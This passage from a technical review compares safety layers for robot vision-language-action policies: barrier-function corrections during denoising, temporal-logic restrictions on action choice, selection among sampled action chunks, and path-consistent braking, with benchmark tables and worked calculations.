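English and colleagues predict the positions from the noisy chunk itself, whereas Song and colleagues use the estimate $\hat A$. This choice affects how much the network can contribute. When the positions come from the noisy chunk, the predicted path is mostly random in the first few steps, so the program may correct for collisions that appear only because of the noise. Most of those corrections should fade, by the calculation above, but some could push the policy towards a worse route.

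The program also corrects the chunk after the last denoising step, when the network can no longer adjust the motion in response. That final correction alone makes the finished chunk satisfy the constraint, provided the solver finds a solution. The earlier corrections are useful if they make the final one smaller. Comparing the method with a program that corrects the whole chunk only once, at the end, would test this. English and colleagues compare it only with AEGIS, which handles one action at a time, so their results don't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of correcting during denoising.

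Song and colleagues come closer to that comparison. On a real arm, they tested their soft method, which guides the motion during denoising, against a program that optimised π0.5's finished actions for low collision cost, closeness to the original motion and progress to the goal. Each method had ten trials with a fixed barrier, ten with an obstacle that appeared suddenly and ten with a person in the way. The soft method did better in all three cases, and Song and colleagues observed that a badly unsafe motion was hard to repair once it had been fully generated. The result suggests that correcting the motion early helps, although thirty trials per method is not many and the result may depend on how well they tuned the competing optimiser.

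### Where the gain on SafeLIBERO comes from

Across all of SafeLIBERO, English and colleagues' method had a collision avoidance rate of 82.8% and a task success rate of 81.6%. Each cell below gives these two rates and the average number of time steps per episode.

| Suite | AEGIS | Correction during denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 75.5%, 73.3%, 188 | 76.5%, 76.8%, 186 |
| Goal | 81.5%, 75.3%, 180 | 88.3%, 87.3%, 208 |
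| Object | 74.8%, 80.3%, 201 | 84.0%, 85.8%, 306 |
| Long | 79.6%, 43.8%, 480 | 82.5%, 76.8%, 500 |
| All | 77.9%, 68.1%, 262 | 82.8%, 81.6%, 300 |

The abstract speaks of improvements of 6.3% and 19.8%. Those are relative gains, and they correspond to 5 and 13.5 percentage points.

English and colleagues almost certainly took the AEGIS column from the AEGIS paper, though they don't state its source. The collision avoidance and task success rates match exactly, and a new run of 1,600 episodes would be very unlikely to reproduce them because π0.5 starts every chunk from fresh random noise.

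English and colleagues used exact obstacle positions to test the control method separately from perception, whereas AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images. This difference could easily account for the whole five-point gain in collision avoidance. Agarwal's filter, which also corrects one action at a time, reached a collision avoidance rate of 85.6% with exact obstacle data in stationary scenes, slightly above the 82.8% that English and colleagues reported. However, his filter also protects the wrist and forearm, and rates from different papers are not strictly comparable.

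Knowing where the bottle is explains less of the gain in task success, especially the 33-point gain on the Long suite. English and colleagues attribute that gain to correcting during denoising, which gives the policy a chance to adapt, whereas late corrections add up over a long task. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with what Song and colleagues saw.

But the episodes seem to have had different time limits. On one Object task, the unfiltered policy failed in all 50 episodes and the average episode length was exactly 300 steps, so those runs apparently stopped at 300. With correction during denoising, the average exceeds 300 steps in four of the eight Object scenarios, which would be impossible under that limit. In one of those four, the new method averaged 484 steps and AEGIS only 195, though both succeeded 68% of the time. Some of the new method's successes elsewhere would presumably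 have counted as failures under the shorter limit, and the same may be true on the Long suite. English and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to the policy, which sometimes outputs actions that do nothing when its camera images are uninformative.

English and colleagues also don't mention locking the gripper's rotation, but this probably doesn't matter, because AEGIS had the same overall task success with and without a lock.

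The new method does not always beat AEGIS. On one Object task with the obstacle next to the target, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their distance formula underestimates the clearance some shapes need. The formula measures along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle. This is quick, but it often overestimates the distance to a separate obstacle and never underestimates it. For example, if the obstacle's centre is 8 cm away along the gripper's shortest axis and 10 cm away along its longest, the formula puts the gripper's surface 4.7 cm from that centre. The true distance is 4.0 cm, so the 0.7 cm error uses up more than half of the one-centimetre margin.

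### What the proofs cover

If a finished chunk meets the constraints of English and colleagues, then $h_j \ge (1-\gamma)^j h_0$ at every predicted position, so a gripper that starts outside the margin stays outside it. English and colleagues do not prove that the solver always finds such a chunk. Other researchers have tried to prove more about the denoising itself, mostly for planners that output a path instead of velocity commands.

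In 2023, Xiao and colleagues introduced SafeDiffuser, which puts control barrier functions inside a diffusion planner. It treats each waypoint of the unfinished path as a system that changes during denoising, and forces it into the safe set before denoising ends. According to Gadginmath and colleagues, SafeDiffuser enforces this deadline with a gain that grows without limit as the end approaches, which can cause abrupt steering.

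Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, reran it in a simulated maze with two circular obstacles and found a different problem. Two of its three versions kept every waypoint safe. But in 100% of one version's runs and 72% of the other's, some waypoints got stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours moved on, leaving a gap in the path. Yang and colleagues call this a local trap. The third version had traps in 69% of runs and slightly violated the safety constraint.

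SafeFlowMatcher criticizes constraining every intermediate sample. The robot never executes those samples, so making them safe gains nothing, and the repeated corrections distort the path. The method therefore works in two phases. First, the network generates a complete path without safety corrections, usually in a single step. The flow time then restarts, and the program moves this path along the network's velocity plus a safety correction. It scales the network's velocity by a factor that shrinks to zero, so that the network stops influencing the path towards the end.

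The safety condition in the second phase is stronger than an ordinary barrier condition. Write $s$ for the flow time elapsed in that phase and $m$ for the required margin. While a waypoint is short of the margin, its clearance has to increase at a rate of at least

$$\frac{dh}{ds} \ge k\,(m-h)^\rho, \qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

Under an ordinary condition the shortfall $m-h$ would decay exponentially and never quite reach zero. Here it reaches zero after at most

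$$\frac{(m-h_0)^{1-\rho}}{k\,(1-\rho)},$$

where $h_0$ is the clearance at the start. With $\rho = 0.5$ and a shortfall of 0.25 this comes to $1/k$. Yang and colleagues also let the program relax the condition early in the phase. If it applies in full only from $s = 0.5$, then $k$ must be at least 2 for the waypoint to arrive before the phase ends at $s = 1$.

The theorem states that every waypoint enters the safe set within this time and stays there. By design, it does not cover the first phase. It also does not cover the line between two waypoints, so a path with a gap could have all its waypoints in safe places and still run through an obstacle. Avoiding traps is therefore a safety matter too. In 100 maze runs, Yang and colleagues recorded no traps with SafeFlowMatcher. When they used the same trained network but enforced safety throughout denoising, traps appeared in 12% to 100% of runs,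 depending on the version. This is fairly strong evidence against constraining a path while it is still mostly noise.

It does not transfer directly to the method of English and colleagues, which also corrects at every step. Their chunk consists of velocities, and each position is the sum of the movements before it, so one waypoint cannot stay behind while the next moves on. A bad correction would appear as a stalled or sudden movement instead.

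Constricting barrier functions offer another answer to the problem with noisy samples. Gadginmath and colleagues do constrain every one of them, but loosely at first. They measure how badly the initial noise violates the constraint, call this $e_0$, and then require in the simplest version

$$h(A^\tau) + e_0\,\tau \ge 0 .$$

If the first random path goes 5 cm past the margin around the bottle, then after one of ten steps it may still be 4.5 cm past it, and halfway through it may be 2.5 cm past. At $\tau = 0$ the allowance is gone. Write $\tilde h$ for the left-hand side. The theorem assumes that each correction satisfies

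$$\tilde h(A^{\tau-\delta}) \ge (1-a\delta)\,\tilde h(A^\tau), \qquad a\delta \le 1 .$$

Since $\tilde h$ starts non-negative and each step multiplies its lower bound by a non-negative number, it stays non-negative, and the finished sample is safe. Every intermediate sample is also safe, but only in the relaxed sense. The guarantee holds for the discrete steps a computer takes, an advantage over a continuous-time proof.

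The algorithm enforces only a linear approximation of that inequality, because the exact version would be too hard to solve at each step. Gadginmath and colleagues give no bound on the accumulated error, but every final sample in their experiments met its constraint.

In those experiments, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table using a diffusion policy trained only on this task. The constraint limits only how sharply the commanded motion may bend. Gadginmath and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work because it requires a model of how actions change the robot's position. Yang and colleagues likewise trained a separate planner for each environment: the maze, two simulated walking robots and an arm that stacks blocks.

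A project page without named authors, *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, applies the idea to a general VLA, π0. The method merges the barriers for all the actions in a chunk into one smooth function. The usual form of such a function is

$$h_{\text{all}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{j} e^{-\kappa h_j},$$

which is never larger than the smallest $h_j$, so if $h_{\text{all}}$ is non-negative then every action is safe. The price is some extra margin. For ten equal clearances and $\kappa = 5$ per centimetre, it is $\ln(10)/5$, or about half a centimetre.

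In more than 150 trials on a small real arm, π0 alone stayed in the safe region 15% of the time and completed the task 75% of the time. With an outer filter, both rates were 68%. With the barrier inside the denoising process, they were 100% and 77%. The obstacles were a flat plane above the table and a sphere at a given position, so an outer filter with the correct coordinates should rarely have let the arm cross them. Its 68% safety rate may therefore reflect a weak implementation. The page gives no proof of its claimed guarantee that the chunk stays in the safe set "in the denoising time".

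A proof in denoising time shows that the finished chunk describes a safe motion if the barrier is correct, but the arm can still lag behind its commands and the bottle can still move. English and colleagues check a chunk only when the policy generates it, so at 20 commands a second, ten actions run for half a second without another check. A filter on each outgoing action could cover that interval, but it would bring back the late corrections that the method is meant to avoid.

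### Few steps and little time

Yang and colleagues used 256 correction steps in their main comparison, although they report that the paths remained safe with as few as four. A VLA typically takes four to ten denoising steps per chunk. Each step is large, and a linear approximation of the constraint becomes less accurate as the steps get larger.

The error is harmless for clearance from a single obstacle without hollows. The distance to such a shape is a convex function of position, and a linear approximation of a convex function never exceeds it, so the gripper is always at least as far away as the approximation indicates. The limit on bending in the experiment by Gadginmath and colleagues curves the other way, so the approximation can allow a motion that breaks the limit. With several obstacles, the clearance is the distance to the nearest one, which is not a convex function, and a long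 jump can carry the path away from one bottle and into another.

Long jumps also cause overshoot. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in FreeBar, a method that uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. To avoid pauses, a robot can carry out one chunk while the policy computes the next, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. FreeBar pulls the start of the new chunk towards the actions the robot is already committed to. The pull must reduce the mismatch at a rate proportional to $1/\tau$, which becomes very large near the end of generation. If the rate constant were 6 and the network's own velocity made no difference, the formula would shift the chunk in the last step by three times the remaining mismatch. FreeBar therefore caps the correction. The paper describes its result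 as a property of the idealised continuous process, not as a formal guarantee of invariance.

A safety layer that uses the same robot software could correct only the actions that come after the computing delay, because the actions the robot executes during the delay are already fixed.

Denoising is already the slow part of generating an action, which leaves little time for extra computation. *MambaAct* (2026) reports that ten denoising steps account for 70.1% of the time π0.5 needs to go from image to action. Designers who want a faster policy will try to use fewer steps, which gives a safety layer fewer chances to intervene and the network fewer chances to adapt.

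The added computing time depends mostly on whether the method has to differentiate through a large network. The program of English and colleagues doesn't, and it would add less than 10 milliseconds per chunk even if it ran after all ten steps. FreeBar also uses a closed formula, and Yu and colleagues measured over 45% less computing time per chunk than with Real-Time Chunking, an earlier method for the same purpose that sends gradients back through the policy. In the block-pushing test, the method of Gadginmath and colleagues added 16 milliseconds, spread over 100 denoising steps, to a policy that took 47. OmniGuide adds more time. On a single graphics processor, it lowered the control rate from 30 to around 15 updates a second, partly because it also has to reconstruct the scene from camera images.

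The loss of motion quality varies just as much. The block-pushing test showed no measurable loss in task reward, which averaged 0.92 both before and after correction, although the unconstrained policy had exceeded the limit on bending 14 times per episode. But motions that respect a limit on bending are close to what the policy produces anyway, whereas a detour round an obstacle requires a larger change. In the maze, Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the network's velocity in the second phase made the path smoother up to a point and then visibly distorted it. Gadginmath and colleagues prove a bound on how far their corrections can change the distribution of outputs, but it applies only to models that add fresh noise at each denoising step, which π0 and π0.5 don't do.

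All these methods need a policy that builds its actions in stages. Yu and colleagues exclude models that generate tokens one after another and models that produce a chunk in a single pass, because neither has an unfinished motion to correct.

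## Restricting the choice among candidate actions

If a policy outputs tokens, a safety layer can go through its list of possible actions and remove those that break a rule, although there is no unfinished motion to correct. Policies that generate whole chunks of actions from noise provide no such list, but they can produce several different chunks for the same scene, and the layer can choose among those.

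Most research on removing candidate actions has used robots that drive around a house. Their policies choose from a small set of moves, such as driving forward 20 centimetres or turning by 30 degrees, so a computer can check every move at each step.

### Rules that cover a whole journey

A rule like "always stay out of this room" has to hold at every step, while other rules only have to be met once before a deadline. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is looking for a TV remote but has limited battery, so it must also reach a charger within 60 steps.

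Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation that can express both. It starts from conditions on the robot's state, such as being within half a metre of the charger, and adds operators for when they must hold. $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means at every step and $\mathbf{F}$ ("eventually") means at least once. With $\neg$ for "not", the two rules are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{room} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\text{charger}.$$

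A further operator, $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"), handles order, as in "do not dock until you have checked the stove".

STL also gives each path a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. A basic condition has the form $\mu(x) > 0$, and its score is $\mu(x)$ itself. For the charger, $\mu$ can be 0.5 minus the distance in metres. The scores of longer rules follow from those of their parts:

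$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)\big),$$

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi) = \min_{t}\,\rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,\varphi) = \max_{0 \le t \le 60} \rho(\varphi, t).$$

A robot that passes the forbidden room at distances of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.9 metres scores 0.4, its closest approach. This score is the smallest value of a barrier function $h$ along the path. The score for the charger also depends only on the robot's closest approach, but here closer is better. A robot that gets within 0.3 metres of the charger scores 0.2, and one that never gets closer than 2 metres scores −1.5.

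### Checking one step ahead

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Ganlath et al., 2025) introduces SafeDec, which uses STL rules to restrict a policy's choice of action. SafeDec predicts where each available action would take the robot, using a simple motion model in which the robot drives along its heading or turns. If the predicted state would break a rule, SafeDec sets that action's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the action a probability of zero. Evaluating the rules takes about 0.01 milliseconds per step.

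Checking one move ahead is enough to keep the robot out of the forbidden room. The check rules out any action that would take the robot inside. Turning on the spot never does, so at least one action always remains.

This check fails on the charger rule. Suppose the robot has 6 metres left to drive, which takes 30 moves, and only 29 moves remain. It can no longer arrive in time, but no single next move breaks the rule. The check detects a violation only at the last step, when every action leads to one. It can still enforce rules about order, such as "do not enter B before A", because the robot breaks them at a definite moment that can be recognised from its path so far. *SafeDec*, the version of the paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, includes such rules.

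SafeDec also has a soft version, which raises the scores of safer actions and removes none. If $z_i$ is the policy's score for action $i$ and $r_i$ is the robustness of the state it leads to, the new score is

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly safety affects the choice of action. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, an action that ends 10 cm outside the forbidden room gains about 11.05, and one that ends 10 cm inside gains about 9.05. The difference of 2 multiplies the odds in favour of the safe action by about 7.4. If the policy originally assigned the unsafe action ten times the probability of the safe one, the unsafe action remains more likely.

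Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions in simulated houses on three navigation policies, SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer. The rules included forbidden zones of one square metre, a rule that confined the robot to certain rooms, an ordering rule, and a no-return rule that depends on where the robot has already been. They compared both versions with a conventional filter, which replaces any violating action with a default such as turning on the spot. Each cell gives the share of episodes that satisfied the rule and then the task success rate, averaged here over the three policies, with 200 episodes each.

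| Rule | No restriction | Default action | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid zones | 74.8%, 82.3% | 100%, 75.3% | 100%, 77.3% | 87.8%, 80.7% |
| Stay in rooms | 73.0%, 81.3% | 100%, 68.7% | 100%, 72.2% | 87.0%, 76.3% |
| Order | 73.0%, 80.7% | 100%, 68.8% | 100%, 72.0% | 91.7%, 77.5% |
| No return | 82.7%, 79.8% | 100%, 69.7% | 100%, 72.3% | 95.3%, 77.2% |

The hard version completed more tasks than the default action in all twelve combinations of rule and policy, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but the consistent direction makes sense. After SafeDec removes an action, the policy takes the one it ranks next, whereas the default action of turning on the spot brings the robot no closer to its target.

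The soft version trades some safety for more task success. A robot that still enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of eight is of little use if the zone is a stairwell. Kapoor and colleagues argue that keeping every action available helps when the motion model is wrong, since an action that looks slightly unsafe may be fine. They tested both versions with random errors of 1 cm per step and 1 degree per turn, and rule satisfaction fell only a little. SafeDec starts each prediction from the robot's measured position, so such errors don't build up. A constant error in that measurement would shift the whole forbidden zone, and Kapoor and colleagues list accurate localisation as one of their assumptions.

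The results are less consistent when a rule concerns objects. On SafeVLA's rules about fragile and dangerous items, the hard version lowered the average cost from 0.205 to 0.015 for SafeVLA's own policy, but only from 0.192 to 0.115 for FLaRe. Some cost may remain because SafeDec's motion model predicts where the robot will go but not whether it will knock objects over.

An earlier paper by SafeDec's first author, *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024), put the rule into training instead. It trained a path planner on 20,000 example paths, with the text of the STL rule as an extra input. The planner satisfied three test rules in 26%, 75% and 71% of cases, compared with 14%, 41% and 46% for a planner that did not receive the rule. Satisfaction dropped when the rule named regions that differed from those in training.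 A check at inference time avoids this problem because it uses the coordinates to compute whether a path satisfies the rule.

### Asking whether the robot can still comply

Handling the charger requires checking what could happen after the next move. Yüksel and Aksaray use a second policy, $\pi_\varphi$, built only to satisfy the rule $\varphi$. Their program simulates taking each action $a_i$ and then following $\pi_\varphi$ until the deadline. The action passes if the complete path, including the part the robot has already driven, has positive robustness.

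If the robot has 6 metres left to drive and 31 moves remaining, driving towards the charger passes. Turning away fails because the robot would then have to turn back, leaving 29 moves, which cover only 5.8 metres. A few moves earlier, turning away would have passed, and the robot could have kept looking for the remote.

The program then changes the base policy's probabilities as little as possible. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

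$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_i \pi(a_i)\,\log\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Let $S$ be the set of actions that pass. Among all distributions that use only those actions, the closest one is

$$\pi^*(a_i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i)}{\sum_{a_j \in S} \pi_{\text{base}}(a_j)} \quad \text{for } a_i \in S,$$

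and zero for the rest. Suppose the base policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first one fails. The other two have a total of 0.4, so they become $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$ and $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The second action is still three times as likely as the third, and the divergence is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$. An even split would cost 1.06, and always taking the second action would cost 1.20.

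The hard version of SafeDec produces the same probabilities, because excluding an action from a softmax rescales the probabilities of the others in proportion. The two methods differ only in which actions they exclude.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the rule if $\pi_\varphi$ could satisfy it from the starting position. In that case, the action $\pi_\varphi$ would take passes the test, so the robot has at least one action to choose. Any action that passes leads to a position from which $\pi_\varphi$ can still satisfy the rule, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. If the robot finishes its main task before satisfying the rule, it then follows $\pi_\varphi$ until it does.

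The experiments used the same three navigation policies. In one demonstration, FLaRe had to find an alarm clock in a house that had one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. Without a rule, it went straight to the bedroom. It was then given a rule that banned the bedroom and required it to start a stay of ten consecutive steps at the charger within 150 steps. With this rule, it charged first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

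In the main test, the target was a laptop, and the rule required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and keep out of two others. Two versions of $\pi_\varphi$ were trained, both by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded for staying inside a "funnel" of allowed robustness values, and the other was trained with a method called TGPO. Each cell again gives rule satisfaction and then task success, over 200 runs.

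| Base policy | No restriction | Funnel-based $\pi_\varphi$ | TGPO-based $\pi_\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 0%, 81.5% | 100%, 71.5% | 100%, 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 0%, 100% | 100%, 97.5% | 100%, 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 0%, 100% | 100%, 99.0% | 100%, 95.5% |

The unrestricted policies' zeros were expected, because those policies had no information about the three regions. Task success is more informative. SPOC, which learned only by imitation, lost the most task success, and Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this to detours that take it into situations its demonstrations did not cover. They also suspect that the TGPO policy can comply from fewer places than a better $\pi_\varphi$ could, so the test rejects actions that the better policy would have allowed. The choice of second policy lowered SPOC's task success by 12.5 percentage points. All these runs took place in one house with one laptop,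 so the size of the losses elsewhere is unknown.

The 100% depends on strong assumptions. The program needs a map with the walls, the fixed furniture and every region in the rule, and nothing on the map may move. The robot must respond to each command exactly as the model predicts, and the set of actions must be finite. A VLA that outputs continuous velocities near a person's hand meets none of these conditions. Even for a robot on wheels, the test allows the search for the remote to continue until the last possible moment, so if a wheel slips after that, the robot will be late. To leave a margin, an engineer could write 50 steps into the rule instead of 60.

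The method also needs $\pi_\varphi$. Although the base policy stays frozen, both tested versions of $\pi_\varphi$ had to be trained to satisfy the rule. Yüksel and Aksaray note that an optimisation program could replace them, though it would take more computation when the rule covers many steps.

### Routes the policy would not take

The base policy may not comply even when a second policy still could. This doesn't matter in Yüksel and Aksaray's method, because the robot can switch to $\pi_\varphi$ whenever necessary. Without such a backup, the relevant quantity is the probability that the base policy will finish safely after each action.

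Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive how this should affect the choice. Leaving out their extra terms for reward and cost, the correct probability of an action is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\times P(\text{safe completion} \mid a).$$

In the earlier example, the two actions had probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If the policy would finish safely in 20% of cases after the first and 90% after the second, multiplying gives 0.06 and 0.09, which rescale to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. Kapoor and colleagues start from much the same ideal, the policy's own distribution over whole sequences that obey the rule. But removing actions one step at a time does not reproduce that distribution, because it ignores how likely the policy is to finish safely after each remaining action.

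Nobody can compute the second factor exactly while the robot is driving. Nguyen and colleagues approximate it with a score based on the recent history, and apply it only when an alarm indicates trouble. In one episode they selected, the robot had to find an apple and kept retrying a blocked move. The unmodified policy failed with a safety cost of 23. The soft version of SafeDec stopped early at a cost of 3 without finding the apple, and their method found it at a cost of 11. Across six test settings, their method lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

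### Choosing among sampled chunks

Running π0 or a similar model several times on one image gives several candidate chunks. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses these candidates to make a robot follow instructions such as "grab the box, then pour into the left bowl". It expresses the instructions in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL in which conditions are only true or false and steps have no deadlines.

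A program turns the instruction into an automaton, a diagram whose states record how much of it the robot has completed. A learned predictor then estimates, for each candidate chunk, which event will probably happen next. The robot executes the chunk with the highest expected progress,

$$U(A) = \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid A)\,\gamma^{d(q')},$$

where $d(q')$ is the number of transitions still missing from automaton state $q'$ and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. A state from which the robot can no longer fulfil the instruction counts as zero.

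This score favors safe chunks but does not rule out risky ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot is one event from the end. A chunk with a 95% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of an irreversible violation scores 0.95, while a harmless chunk that makes no progress scores 0.9, so the robot chooses the riskier chunk.

Zoellner and colleagues' method trains more components than the others in this group: the behaviour policy itself, the event predictor and, for an optional extra step, a model of the robot's motion. All three learn from the same demonstrations, which need labels for events such as "light on". None is trained on instructions, so a new instruction requires no retraining as long as it uses the same events. In simulated manipulation, the robot fulfilled six composite instructions in 94.3% of runs on average. A real arm poured alternately into two bowls for three full cycles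 in all five trials.

In three further tests, the robot also had to follow a safety rule that the predictor had no label for, such as avoiding a region. Selection did not account for these rules, and the robot both completed the task and kept the rule in only 14% of runs. The optional step raised this to 92.7% by changing the selected chunk, following the gradient of the rule's robustness through the motion model. The improvement therefore came from correcting an action rather than choosing one. Zoellner and colleagues do not guarantee that the robot fulfils every instruction, since the program looks only one event ahead.

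Sampling more candidates should improve the chance of finding a safe one, but only if the checker judges them correctly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), using a π0.5 policy adapted to LIBERO-Safety. They sampled up to 75 action chunks at a time, simulated five steps of each, and executed the one with the best score, which weighted safety and progress equally. With an exact simulator, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. When the simulator misplaced objects or made the arm too strong or too weak, the share fell only to 9.1%.

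Sampling more candidates can make the choice less safe because a larger sample also contains more misjudged action chunks. If 1% of chunks look safe and attractive but are unsafe, a sample of 5 contains at least one of them 5% of the time, and a sample of 75 does so 53% of the time. Such a chunk often has the highest score. Khattar and colleagues counted these errors for a rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation before choosing. On the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In one group of tasks near a simulated human hand, the share of episodes with violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75.

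Choosing randomly among the high-scoring chunks, with better-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped somewhat. When the simulated arm was too weak, this lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single degree of randomness was best for all the errors tested.

### When every candidate is unsafe

A wheeled robot can nearly always turn on the spot, so a rule against entering a room rarely leaves it without an allowed action unless somebody pushes it inside. The rule is then already broken, and the hard version of SafeDec would set every action's score to minus infinity, which makes the softmax undefined. The soft version still returns an action. In Yüksel and Aksaray's method, a slipping wheel can leave no action that passes, and the robot then follows $\pi_\varphi$, which still takes it toward the charger, though it may arrive late.

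The danger is greater with sampled chunks because the candidates all come from one policy. If each candidate had an independent 90% chance of hitting the wine bottle, all the candidates in a sample of ten would hit it 35% of the time, and all those in a sample of 75 almost never would. But a policy that has learned only the direct route to the bowl produces 75 versions of that route, so sampling more doesn't help. The layer then needs a method that can change a motion, for instance during denoising.

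A method that restricts the choice among candidate actions needs a rule for what to do when none of them passes. The strict selection rule of Khattar and colleagues picks no action, which is reasonable if the arm can safely hold still. In the method of Nguyen and colleagues, the robot instead carries out the action that the policy originally sampled, which they acknowledge may be a dead end. This keeps the robot working but removes the protection when the checks have found nothing safe.

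*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) lets the robot reject all the sampled actions. A vision-language model judges them, and statistical calibration turns its judgements into a shortlist that can include "none of the above". If several actions remain, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks for further training of the policy.

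## Braking without leaving the policy's intended path

When a policy's motion isn't safe at full speed, the robot can follow the same path more slowly or stop partway. Pushing the gripper aside gets the robot past obstacles that braking alone can't get it past, but it also takes the robot to places the demonstrators never went, where the policy's next actions are unreliable.

### How a correct intervention can ruin the task

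Suppose a filter correctly lifts the gripper 15 cm so that it clears the wine bottle. The policy then computes its next chunk of actions from a camera image taken 15 cm higher than any in the demonstrations. Training didn't include images like this, so the arm may hover or move to the wrong side of the table. That takes it still farther from the demonstrations, and the next image resembles them even less.

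Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS. The arm avoided the obstacle but then failed the task, because the filter had driven it to heights that are rare in the base policy's training data. The policy behaved erratically there and did not bring the arm back to the goal.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, describe the problem as a change in the distribution of states. Let $e(s)$ be the gap between the policy's action in state $s$ and one that would complete the task. Training makes

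$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_0}[e(s)]$$

small, where $p_0$ is the distribution of states in the demonstrations. With a filter, the robot visits states from another distribution $p_S$, and its success depends on $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_S}[e(s)]$. The second average can be large even when the first is close to zero. An engineer can't easily work out $p_S$ in advance, because it depends on the policy, the filter and the scene together.

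### From an action chunk to a timed trajectory

Path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), developed by Römer and colleagues, avoids the problem by changing only the arm's speed and not its path. The arm therefore always stops at a position the policy was going to reach anyway.

Each action in the chunk is a set of changes in the joint angles. Adding these changes to the current angles gives a list of waypoints $\hat q_0, \dots, \hat q_h$, which fixes the path but not the timing. PACS then computes the fastest trajectory through all of them,

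$$\min\; t_h \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(t_k) = \hat q_k \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, h,$$

within limits on each joint's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk.

Earlier path-consistent filters for learned policies accepted one goal position at a time and planned for the robot to stop there. If a policy output a chunk of actions, the robot would have to stop at every waypoint or skip some.

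On the real arm, PACS preserves only about a fifth of a second of the intended path at a time. The robot carries out six actions from each chunk, nominally 33 milliseconds each, and the policy then produces a new chunk from a fresh image. The longer motion stays close to the demonstrations only because each new chunk starts from a position like those in the policy's training data.

### Keeping a stopping motion ready

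To decide when to brake, PACS computes everywhere that the robot and nearby people could be before the robot comes to rest. This is called reachability analysis. The reachable set of a moving thing at time $t$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\chi(t; x_0, u(\cdot)) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(\cdot) \in \mathcal{U}\},$$

where $\chi$ is the state it reaches from the starting state $x_0$ with the inputs $u(\cdot)$. For the robot, this is a narrow band around the planned motion, as wide as its largest tracking error. For a person, $\mathcal{X}_0$ covers the measurement error and $\mathcal{U}$ allows movement in any direction up to a speed limit.

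Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues present the checking software in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). They assume that no part of a person's body moves faster than 1.6 metres a second, a limit taken from a machine-safety standard. The exact reachable sets generally cannot be computed, so the software uses larger sets made of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). The extra size can make the robot brake unnecessarily, but it cannot make the software miss a possible contact.

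At each control step, up to a thousand times a second, the program joins the next short piece of the intended motion to a failsafe trajectory, which brings the robot to a full stop along the same path. If the combined trajectory passes the safety check, the robot carries out the intended piece. Otherwise, it carries out the failsafe trajectory that passed most recently.

The guarantee follows by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. At every later step, it either gets a new stopping motion that has passed the check or follows the last one that did, so it always has a checked way to stop. A check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.64 milliseconds for the CBF filter that Römer and colleagues used as a baseline.

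A rough calculation gives the distances involved. Suppose one joint turns at 1.25 radians a second with the gripper 40 cm from its axis, so the gripper moves at 0.5 metres a second. If braking uses the limits that Römer and colleagues set for the real arm (10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for jerk), the joint stops in

$$\frac{1.25}{10} + \frac{10}{400} = 0.15 \text{ seconds}.$$

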